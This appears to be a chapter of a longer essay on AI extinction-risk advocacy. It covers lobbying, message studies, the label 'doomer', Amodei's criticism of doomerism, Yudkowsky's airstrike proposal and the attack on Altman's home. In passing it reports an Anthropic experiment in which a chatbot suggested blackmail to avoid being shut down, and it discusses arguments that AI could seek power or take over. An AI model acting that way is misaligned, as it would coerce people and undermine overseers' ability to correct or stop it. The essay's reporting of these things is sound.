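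ControlAI's staff speak bluntly in meetings with lawmakers, but the statement they offer them to sign is in professional policy language. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It also calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI. A lawmaker can sign it without believing that AI will kill everyone and without supporting a ban.

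Even so, the results are good evidence that blunt talk doesn't put off every politician. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among its supporters. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons hadn't considered it by early May. Ministers are harder to reach. The review found 530 documented ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies over roughly the same period, and about one with ControlAI.

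### Paying people with bigger audiences

ControlAI found the public harder to reach than backbenchers. When The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on the campaign, the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel from 2025 and 2026 had a total of just over 8,000 views. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

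The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required that 60% of their content in that time deal with AI's effects on society. That could mean lost jobs as well as catastrophe.

Paying creators could expose advocates to a new version of the concealment charge. A labelled sponsorship is fairly safe, since viewers know that somebody paid and can look up who. A fellowship is harder to see because it can change what a creator talks about for two months without any single video looking like an advertisement. US rules on paid endorsements deal with products and services, so they may not cover a video about extinction. A viewer who trusts a creator's judgement about which subjects matter would want to know about the 60% rule. The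 creator should mention the fellowship in every video it supports, even when the script is entirely their own.

A paid presenter may also doubt the warning he delivers. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, told the newspaper that he takes the warnings seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He said so publicly and has interviewed people with opposing views, so he is a poor example of deception. But it is odd for a campaign that prides itself on candour to pay for a warning from someone who mostly doubts it.

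Wanting views also leads creators to use less careful language. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown, but the video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

### What the experiments found

Messages about extinction do badly when people compare them with other worries about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages were about children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health or weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four random messages. Jobs and children scored highest and existential risk lowest, though among 18-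 to 24-year-olds it came fourth of the six themes.

This kind of test only ranks messages against each other, so people who found other messages more compelling may still be moved by the extinction message. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than phoning a senator, and the test took place almost a year before Coxon's resignation put extinction in the news.

Many more people agree with a calm statement about extinction. In 2023, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and 26% disagreed, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The most common objection was that other problems mattered more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 poll in which 70% of US voters agreed, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Many people agree with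 the warning in a poll but worry more about other problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines about catastrophe, present harms or AI's benefits, and showed a control group no headlines. In two of the experiments, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The catastrophe headlines didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. One experiment gave weak evidence that people came to see present harms as less serious, but the larger follow-up didn't.

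That weakens the charge that extinction talk distracts ordinary readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it leaves open whether such talk diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention, where AI ethics critics think most of the damage happens.

A small pilot, *Effective AI Outreach*, found that after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risk, 79% of participants said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. People who have just read a warning may feel they ought to say it affected them, and the published summary does not compare the material with any other message.

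None of these studies measured what people thought of the messenger, so they don't show which style makes advocates look less like a cult. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with jobs and children, then linking those worries to broader rules, such as safety testing and independent audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They admit that such a campaign could stall at something like parental controls for chatbots. They published their plan openly, but few parents will read it before signing a petition. A parent who joins to protect children from chatbots and later learns that the organisers mainly fear extinction may feel misled, much as a senator might on finding the forum posts behind a policy paper.

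## Should advocates reject the word "doomer" or use it themselves?

Opponents have largely chosen the name for AI safety advocates, though advocates can still word their policies carefully. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that super PACs with money from Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Donald Trump were calling the AI safety community "doomers". David Sacks, who had left the White House and launched his own super PAC, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI.

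Some advocates ask people to stop using the word. Others call themselves doomers, hoping to weaken the insult. The choice matters for the cult charge because "doomer" describes a kind of person rather than an argument, which makes it easier to accuse advocates of being in a cult.

### How a word about oil reached AI

People called themselves doomers before anyone used the word as an insult for AI researchers. By 2008 the word was common on internet forums about peak oil, where members expected oil production to fail and society to collapse. Some gave up, while others prepared. One member, a US Army Ranger, advised his fellow doomers to keep a positive attitude.

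In 2018 users of the message board 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon of a man in his twenties, with a dark beanie and a cigarette, who had stopped trying. Soon afterwards the word spread to discussions of climate change, where it usually means someone who thinks it is too late to act. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked "doomist framing", arguing that it leads to the same inaction as denial.

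In AI the roles are reversed, because the people called doomers are mostly asking for action and their accusers mostly want less of it. Much of the hostile use of the word comes from effective accelerationists, or e/accs, who want people to build AI as fast as possible. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, called the word "basically a group signifier" in TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, because it places both the speaker and the target on a side.

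Still, advocates supplied some of the material for the "doomer" label. The term "P(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, seems to have begun with a programmer's comment on LessWrong in 2009. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky announced that he and his institute, MIRI, would pursue "death with dignity", which meant helping people accept their fate. Some readers took it for an April Fools' joke, according to DT Next. Others were upset, and at least one said it had finally persuaded them to work on the problem. People who had accepted death would not campaign for a worldwide halt, as MIRI does, but anyone who wants to argue that doomers are resigned can quote the announcement.

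### Certain, resigned or just gloomy

"Doomer" can mean someone who thinks extinction is likely enough to be worth preventing, that it will probably happen, or that it is inevitable. The first meaning fits everyone who sincerely signed the 2023 extinction statement, and the second fits Yudkowsky. Hardly anyone who works on AI risk fits the third, although that is roughly what the word means in arguments about the climate. When one rationalist asked people at a party what the word meant, their answers ranged from having a P(doom) of at least 80% to being worried with a P(doom) of 5%.

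Rob Bensinger of MIRI has proposed a more exact vocabulary, which AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* sets out. People who put the risk below 2% are "AGI risk fractionalists", those from about 2% to 20% are "AGI-wary", those from 20% to 80% are "AGI-alarmed", and anyone higher is "AGI-grim". On this scale, the median researcher in Katja Grace's latest survey, at 10%, is AGI-wary, and Dario Amodei, who criticises "doomerism", at 25%, is AGI-alarmed. The two figures are answers to different questions, so the comparison is rough. The scale is better than a single word, but almost nobody uses it.

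The word also suggests a gloomy temperament, but the journalist Garrison Lovely's interviews with 20 people for "The AI doomers feel undeterred" (MIT Technology Review, December 2025) offer some evidence against that. In his introduction, reprinted in Obsolete as *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, he calls them doomers but adds that many would rather be called AI safety advocates. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users that August, and most of the people he interviewed said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than before. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research. The interviewees were as committed to the cause as ever, so this shows only that they revise their forecasts, but people who are glad to do so don't sound gloomy.

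Sacks concluded from GPT-5 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, told Lovely that the case for worry "isn't about imminence". Both could be partly right, since some advocates had predicted AGI within a few years and others hadn't. Because both groups were called doomers, Sacks could count the first group's missed predictions against everybody.

### The case for dropping it

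The fullest objection to the word came from a rationalist who was addressing friends and colleagues as much as enemies. It starts from the investor and essayist Paul Graham's view that people argue badly about politics and religion because both become part of their identity. New evidence can change the belief that AI will probably kill us, but "I am a doomer" is closer to an identity, and someone who gives it up may disappoint their friends. The label also lets opponents dismiss the person without addressing the argument.

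The same writer regretted pressuring someone to conform by reacting with surprise to their unexpected P(doom). This is a small example of the groupthink that accusers describe. If the writer is right about identity, advocates who call themselves doomers will make that part of the cult charge slightly more true.

The writer preferred that people say what they mean, for example "people who put the chance of doom above 80%". The phrase is clumsy, but that might encourage people to discuss ideas instead of each other.

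A critic of the movement replied that this was unrealistic. Advocates were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme, so other people would talk about it and needed a name for it. He had been told that "AI safety" now referred to somebody else and that "doomer" was rude. He decided he would rather be rude than inaccurate, and promised to switch as soon as advocates agreed on a name.

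It's a good reply, and the attempts to find a substitute support it. "AI pessimist" would include Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who are very pessimistic about AI but scorn the idea that it will wipe us out. "MIRI-style pessimist" pleased several people in the discussion, including the writer who had raised the objection, but it means nothing to someone who hasn't heard of MIRI. A separate search ended with "AI prepper", which sounds like someone who stockpiles supplies for a disaster.

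People in AI safety circles also use the word. One participant said that people at Open Philanthropy and in nearby Berkeley offices often used it without meaning it as an insult. But Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who studied the Bay Area's AI safety scene, told TechTarget that he had never heard anyone there call themselves a doomer. They may both be right, if people use the word for their colleagues but not for themselves.

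### Safety, alignment, notkilleveryoneism

An essay in the magazine Palladium explains why the movement has no agreed name. Its members first called themselves AI safety advocates. Then people with smaller worries, such as biased chatbots, began to use "safety" for their own work, partly to borrow the prestige of the scientists who feared extinction. The movement switched to "AI alignment", which means making an AI's goals match human values, and lost that name in the same way. Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", which other groups were unlikely to adopt, but most of the people it described didn't want it.

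Some rationalists rejected the claim that the movement had renamed itself, and one had the impression that "alignment" meant preventing extinction from the start. Even Yudkowsky's coinage was not fully accurate, because some people who fear an AI takeover think it might leave many humans alive.

Changing the name doesn't seem to have removed the bad reputation. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an AI researcher recalls a colleague who said he did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". The researcher thinks that five years earlier he might have said the reverse, that he did safety and not alignment. If the two words' reputations can reverse in five years, the embarrassment probably comes from the belief that AI could kill everyone, and any new name associated with that belief will become embarrassing too. A suspicious reader could also take the name changes as another sign of concealment,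 as critics did when people began calling themselves "EA-adjacent".

Palladium apologized for using the name "AI Doomers", saying it lacked another short one, and then argued that the doomers' strategy was "hopelessly confused". It said they had inspired the founding of OpenAI by insisting that superintelligence was possible and enormously powerful. It argued that they were now repeating the mistake with the US government, which would respond by building the technology for its military.

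Rationalists argued about the essay at length. One called it the best sociological account of their efforts in a decade, though he disagreed with much of it. Others objected that it hardly mentioned technical research, the main reason many of them want more time. Several complained that it treated them as one movement. One reader wrote that most policy groups want openness about AI development, more safety research and slower progress in China, and don't aim for a pause.

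This last complaint is also about the name. Palladium's list of doomer organisations includes both the Center for AI Safety and Pause AI, a group that campaigns to stop AI development. Organisations with different goals ordinarily disagree about policy, but calling them both "the Doomers" makes them look like one group that contradicts itself. The military argument doesn't depend on the label, though, and a government that came to believe in superintelligence might well try to build it first.

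### What Liron Shapira gets from the name

Liron Shapira, who has hosted the YouTube show and podcast *Doom Debates* since mid-2024, called himself "a longtime AI doomer" in an interview the show republished as *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*. He said he has worried since 2007, when he started reading Yudkowsky. The interviewer defined a doomer as someone who worries that superintelligent AI could threaten the world and the human species. That is the mildest meaning of the word, and it would include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

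The word appeals partly because it gets attention. Shapira thinks humanity needs a global wake-up call to improve its chances, an argument he made on Steve Bannon's *War Room*, and a polite name is unlikely to provide one. He has also said that fearmongering gets a bad rap, and that "you gotta call the fearmonger to deliver some fear."

The other advantage is that nobody can expose him. A reporter could break the story that a think-tank researcher privately expects extinction, but the host of *Doom Debates* already discloses his view in the show's title. This is about as complete an answer as there is to the charge of concealment, but it doesn't answer the charge of apocalyptic faith and may strengthen it.

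Calling oneself a doomer is a liability when someone else who fears AI does something terrible. In 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and a Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Shapira then answered the accusation in an episode of *Doom Debates!*, arguing that AI doomers are not "calling for violence". Anyone who warns about AI might have to answer Lehane, but advocates who call themselves doomers also have to answer for everyone else who goes by that name.

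### Can "doomer" go the way of "queer"?

Psychologists call it reappropriation when people adopt an insult aimed at them as their own name. *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels*, a 2013 paper by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, reports ten experiments on how this works. In the first experiments, people were more willing to apply a derogatory name for their group to themselves when they felt that the group had power. Feeling personally powerful did not make them more willing.

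In the later experiments, people who labelled themselves with an insult felt more powerful. Observers also saw them and their group as more powerful, and the analysis indicated that this was why observers then judged the insult less negatively. None of this happened when people called themselves something neutral, such as "woman", or used a label for a majority, such as "straight". In the explanation summarised by the Association for Psychological Science's *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur*, power is control over valuable things and a word can be one of them, so someone who calls himself queer takes the word away from people who used it against him.

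This suggests that Shapira could be right, but there are several reasons to doubt that the result applies to "doomer". Galinsky and colleagues had in mind insults that reinforce a group's lower status, and words like "queer" attack people for what they are. If such a word stops being insulting, there is no further criticism to answer. But "doomer" attacks people for an opinion, which may be wrong, so even if the word became as neutral as "economist", people could still ask for evidence that AI will kill us all.

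Looking more powerful was a gain for gay people who had been treated as inferior. But it could hurt AI safety advocates, because it would reinforce their accusers' suspicion that a rich network has infiltrated Washington. The experiments measured how powerful people seemed and how bad the word sounded, while advocates mostly need to be believed. Researchers could cheaply test how the label affects trust by giving people the same warning from a "doomer", an "AI safety researcher" and an unlabeled speaker, and asking how far they trust it.

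People can reclaim an insulting name for their opinion, though. In 1906 the Daily Mail coined "suffragette" to belittle the militant campaigners for women's votes, who adopted it and later used it as the title of their newspaper. It is hard to know how much this improved the word's reputation, because the campaign also won, and winning would have helped almost any name. The suffragettes had an organisation that could adopt the word collectively, but the people called doomers have never agreed on any name, so Shapira is mostly reclaiming "doomer" alone.

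Advocates can also state their fears frankly without using a group name. Ladish told an audience of content creators in Berkeley that he introduces himself to strangers in bars and airports as an AI researcher and then says, "I think we might all die." He said people usually want to hear more. This lets them ask why he believes it before deciding what sort of person he is.

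## Does it help moderates to distance themselves from the most alarming voices?

Moderate advocates can also answer the charge of extremism by conceding that some people who fear AI are too certain and ask for too much, then setting themselves apart from those people. If listeners accept the distinction, the cult charge falls on someone else, usually Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Moderates mostly reject two of his positions. He thinks superhuman AI will almost certainly kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like current methods, and he wants governments to enforce a worldwide ban, by military force if necessary.

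### What Yudkowsky wrote in Time

TIME published Yudkowsky's article on 29 March 2023. The same day, an open letter called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky hadn't signed it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

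The hostile coverage included Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. The headline has some basis in Yudkowsky's text, because he wrote that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

He added two explanations within two days. He first said that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that he had only been honest about what enforcing his could involve. He distinguished lawful from unlawful force and said he didn't endorse the latter. He also said he had never proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that countries should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, so he accepted the risk that the other side would launch a nuclear strike. He admitted that attacking a country that hadn't signed the treaty would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's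 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

Yudkowsky's explanation fits what he wrote, and people who claim that he wanted to "nuke" data centres are wrong. But it doesn't answer critics who understood him and still think the plan is terrible. Vice pointed out that if the United States or China bombed a data centre in the other country, it would start a war. Yudkowsky replies that such a war would be better than extinction, but that argument persuades only people who already think extinction is likely.

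Some objections came from within the movement. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* wrote that a prominent member was now calling for pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. The commenter thought it was time to take seriously the warnings against naive utilitarianism, the habit of choosing actions by adding up their expected consequences, however crazy the actions sound.

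### Amodei against "doomerism"

Dario Amodei distanced himself from the most alarming voices much more publicly on 26 January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words. He urged readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". Without naming anyone, he wrote that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top". He thought they had made a backlash inevitable by sounding like religion or science fiction and calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

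In a footnote, Dario Amodei applied the same rule to optimists. His 2024 essay on AI's benefits, "Machines of Loving Grace", had warned against treating AI as a prophecy of salvation, and he thought prophecies of doom were unhelpful for the same reasons.

Amodei also disagreed with the argument behind the pessimism, which is roughly that an AI trained on many tasks, such as writing apps, proving theorems and designing drugs, will learn to seek power because power helps with nearly all of them, and will take power from us once it is capable enough. Amodei called this a vague conceptual argument that people mistake for proof. He wrote that it assumes an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personas from their training text.

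He concluded that AI turning against us isn't inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but is still a real risk. Models often develop strange behaviour, and some of it could be both persistent and destructive. Although he objects to language reminiscent of science fiction, his own examples resemble it. An AI might rebel because it had read too many stories about rebellious AIs, or decide that it was in a video game whose aim was to exterminate the other players.

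The people Amodei was describing replied quickly. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, TheZvi called Amodei's use of "quasi-religious" an attack on anyone much more worried than Amodei, and a way for him to escape similar attacks. TheZvi blamed the backlash mostly on a coordinated effort by people with economic and political interests. He also noted that Amodei runs a company called Anthropic and had opened his own essay with a scene from Carl Sagan's *Contact*.

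MIRI responded to the argument itself. In the classic example, a dangerous AI wants only paperclips. Yudkowsky explained that he used a single goal because it is easier to describe. An AI that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, has the same reason to seek power. He is right, and Amodei's description of the argument was unfair. But Amodei's other doubt remains, because an AI with a jumble of humanlike habits may not pursue any set of goals so efficiently. TheZvi expects more capable systems to outgrow such habits, but nobody has yet built one capable enough to settle the question.

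Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, complained that AI companies paint their critics as "crazy weirdos" without saying which critics they mean. He made his case at greater length on Liron Shapira's show. Shapira gave one part of the episode *What Dario Amodei Misses in "The Adolescence of Technology"* to "character assassination" and another to what he called the "inevitability" strawman. An AI safety researcher who puts the chance of an AI takeover at around 40% made the complaint more calmly. He accepted that some sensationalists think the risk is very high, but said this is no reason to treat the estimate itself as religious. He added that some alignment researchers at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, think the risk is much higher than Amodei implied.

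Some outsiders read Amodei's essay as he presumably hoped they would. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* said he presented himself as "the adult in the room", on a middle path between doomsday prophets and reckless accelerationists. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. But Quartz called it a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Amodei's distance from the doomers didn't protect him from this criticism, because Quartz suspected him of making a sales pitch, not of preaching a religion.

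### Arguing with the book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gave moderates specific claims to disagree with. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), a hostile review for the magazine Reason, Chilson wrote that the two appear to believe that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligence, which will inevitably kill everyone. The first part misstates their view. The book's title begins with "If", and they campaign for a ban because they think people can still choose not to build superintelligence. Chilson's other complaint, that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, is much harder to answer. Lawfare praised the book's persuasive prose but found its central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions.

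Within the movement, one effective altruist disputed the book's case for doom in a long review, but wrote that the world should do much more to prevent an AI catastrophe and encouraged readers to look for alignment jobs. A defender of the book thanked him for that and praised parts of the review, then published a long rebuttal accusing it of invalid steps and some outright falsehoods. The reviewer acknowledged and corrected several of the errors.

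The reviewer's approach seems a better way for moderates to keep their distance than Amodei's. The reviewer said exactly which claims he rejected, so the reply was mostly about those claims. Amodei objected to how people he didn't name behaved, and much of the reply was about how he had behaved himself.

Some of the critics had a commercial stake in the argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, whose work their critics say will destroy the world. They complained that there was "no single text that unifies the AI safety community", although a cult would be expected to have one. When someone who liked the essay reposted it on the EA Forum, one commenter replied that Yudkowsky had "unsurprisingly" anticipated the demand for empirical evidence in "the sequences", his long series of early essays. That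 reply could be taken as a sign that the community treats the sequences as scripture.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Two days later, someone fired a gun near the house, and police arrested two other people (The Next Web, *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack*, 2026). Altman asked people to tone down their rhetoric about AI.

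Every prominent group that had to answer for Moreno-Gama condemned him. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI had a harder task because online commentators were calling the suspect one of its activists. Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that PauseAI and Stop AI both denied he had ever been a member.

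PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) went beyond a denial and disclosed that the attacker had joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said that none explicitly called for violence and that one was "ambiguous". The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported that he had written on the server in December that it was "time to actually act", and that a moderator had warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

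PauseAI handled this better than Anthropic handled its ties to effective altruism. It disclosed the connection along with its denial, so readers could judge how weak the connection was. The moderator's warning was also better evidence than any statement after the attack, because PauseAI had rejected violence when it had nothing to gain by doing so. None of this can show that talk of extinction had no effect on the attacker, but no group that warns of extinction could prove that about everyone who hears it.

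Three days after the attack, Yudkowsky (2026) argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that unlawful violence couldn't save the world even if someone had no moral objection to it, because a ban on superintelligence works only if it applies everywhere. If someone stopped one researcher, another would find a different piece of the puzzle a few months later, and if one company closed, its rivals would buy the chips. He compared violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which fails however certain the diagnosis is. A treaty is different, he wrote, because people know its rules in advance and can avoid the force behind it.

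Yudkowsky's argument may not do much to reassure people who worry about a movement that makes decisions by counting lives, since it focuses more on whether violence works than on whether it is wrong. PauseAI's flat condemnation was better suited to the public. But Yudkowsky's argument may do more to dissuade a would-be attacker, who presumably already believes he is morally right.

### When extremists help moderates

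The radical flank effect is sociologists' term for how a movement's extreme wing affects support for its moderates. Extremists might make moderates look reasonable by comparison (a contrast effect), or make the whole movement look mad. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in two online experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022).

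Each participant read about two activist groups in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the first group had a moderate or radical agenda, and whether it used moderate or radical tactics. In the animal rights experiment, the radical agenda was to end all human use of animals. Activists with radical tactics blocked traffic, doused meat lorries in blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, activists with radical tactics damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones at employees' cars. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

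| | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,116 | 1,656 |
| Scale for support | 7 points | 100 points |
| Support for the moderate group when the other group was peaceful | 5.01 | 69.31 |
| Support for the moderate group when the other group used radical tactics | 5.25 | 73.15 |
| Difference, in standard deviations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The moderates gained a little support from other groups' radical tactics. If we picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. The gain was about the same for Republicans, Democrats and independents.

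A radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, but it reduced support for the radicals themselves. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when its agenda was radical.

Other studies mostly agree about tactics. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two smaller experiments, with 485 and 455 people. In one, a radical flank raised support for the moderates, while in the other it only lowered support for the radicals. After Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway for a week in 2022, people who had become more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Earlier work by Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff, summarised by Stanford Graduate School of Business, found that extreme protests made people identify less with the causes behind them. That is compatible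 with moderates gaining support, since a protest can drive people away from the protesters and towards a milder group.

The experiments don't support the idea that Yudkowsky helps Amodei just by being more alarming. Yudkowsky's agenda is radical, but his tactics are books, interviews and a draft treaty. The closest match in the experiments is the group that wanted to end all use of animals but marched peacefully, and it gave the moderates no significant boost. PauseAI is in much the same position. The firebomb was a radical tactic, but it was apparently the act of one man whom the groups disowned, whereas participants in the experiments read about organised factions.

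Simpson and colleagues point out that their experiments also made a contrast between the two groups more likely, because people read about one right after the other. They warn that if opponents persuade the public that moderates and radicals are one group, the benefit could shrink or even reverse. Opponents of AI safety work have tried this, for instance when Chris Lehane blamed "doomers" for the attack on Altman. The researchers expected moderates who explicitly separated themselves from radicals to gain more, but they didn't test it.

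If the results carry over to AI at all, they support PauseAI's condemnation of violence much better than they support Amodei's remarks about religion. They also concern support for a group, not whether people think the group is a cult.

### What moderates give up

Marc Andreessen had to argue that an AI risk cult existed. Dario Amodei, who knows the people involved, has since conceded that something like one rose to the top of the debate in 2023. Accusers now only have to argue about who belongs to it, and because Amodei named nobody, they can name whomever they like.

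Caution also makes warnings less clear. TheZvi objected that Amodei wrote about "autonomy" where he could have written that AI might take over or kill everyone. "At some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying," TheZvi wrote. Cautious wording also makes the danger easy to ignore for listeners who would prefer to.

Some lawmakers have listened to the blunt advocates. ControlAI won over about half of the British parliamentarians it briefed. Yudkowsky may have had a smaller success. When people proposing a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. He claimed only that his words had "plausibly" had some effect, and the sequence of events doesn't show much more than that. Attention doesn't always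 lead to action. The Time article came up at a White House press briefing in 2023, and a commenter on the EA Forum compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which officials fail to act on a warning about a comet.

In January 2026 Amodei warned against "doomerism", but by September critics in Washington had made him the face of it. His most determined accusers clearly ignored his attempt to distance himself. He may still have reassured some lawmakers or investors, who had no reason to announce it. His case is also hard to judge because he had changed what he was asking for. In January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and allowed only for a slight moderation while export controls held back autocracies. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, he asked the whole industry to coordinate its pace. Someone who knew only the September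 essay could mistake him for one of the people he had criticised in January.

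## Do public debates with sceptics show that advocates are open to argument?

Dario Amodei criticised people he didn't name, and they answered him from their own blogs and podcasts. But in a public debate, each side has to answer the other immediately, before an audience that may not be friendly. Advocates who agree to debate hope to rebut the charge that they are a closed group, since cults are thought to keep their members away from outsiders who ask awkward questions.

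Debating can show that someone is willing to face a strong opponent, if they choose one, but it can't show that they would change their mind. Debaters have a side to defend and usually do worse if they admit that the other side has a point. Christian apologists and atheists have debated each other for decades, and hardly anyone takes this as a sign that either side is likely to convert.

### The Munk Debate of June 2023

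On 22 June 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates filled Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto for a debate on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Yoshua Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. They faced strong opponents in Yann LeCun, who shared Bengio's Turing Award, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. Tegmark's presence is most relevant to the cult charge, because he leads the Future of Life Institute and is the kind of organiser accusers have in mind.

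The audience voted before and after the debate. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post on a rationalist forum, reports that 67% supported the motion and 33% opposed it at the start. Munk Debates declares the side that gains votes the winner, so LeCun and Mitchell won although nearly two-thirds of the final vote went against them. Global Nerdy, a technology blog, put the gain at 4%, while Munk Debates (2023) relayed a report that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions.

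The vote isn't enough to support that last phrase. A net gain of three points could mean that 3% of people switched, or that 10% went one way and 7% the other. The voting system also failed at the end of the evening, so people had to vote by email, and some probably never did. Suppose 1,000 people voted at the start, 670 for the motion and 330 against, and nobody changed their mind. If 80 supporters didn't vote by email and every opponent did, support would still fall from 67% to 64% (590 out of 920), enough to produce the whole three-point shift.

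Like the 2023 extinction statement, the motion gave no probability. LeCun and Mitchell therefore had to convince even people who thought the risk was small that it was negligible, which is hard to do in one evening.

The forum post is better evidence of openness than the debate. Its author favoured Bengio and Tegmark, was surprised by the result, and asked publicly whether his own side had lost. One reader replied that he was just as surprised by the author's account of the arguments. The two disagreed about who had argued well, so it's not surprising that the audience's views changed little.

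### Do debates move anyone?

Before the debate, 92% of the Toronto audience said they might change their minds. Very few seem to have done so. This was one audience of people who had paid to hear about AI, but the economists Caroline Le Pennec and Vincent Pons found a similar result in elections. They examined 56 televised pre-election debates in several countries and found no effect on how people voted. Voters usually know the parties well, so a debate about an unfamiliar subject such as superintelligence might teach them more. Still, there is little evidence that advocates can win over the public by debating.

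A debate can succeed even if the net shift in votes is small, because two good speakers may win over similar numbers of people. The shift also doesn't measure what the audience thought of the speakers. Someone could leave Roy Thomson Hall still unconvinced by Bengio but sure that he wasn't a cultist, and the Munk vote would record no change. An organiser could easily add a question about the speakers to the ballot.

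### Long conversations and "Doom Debates"

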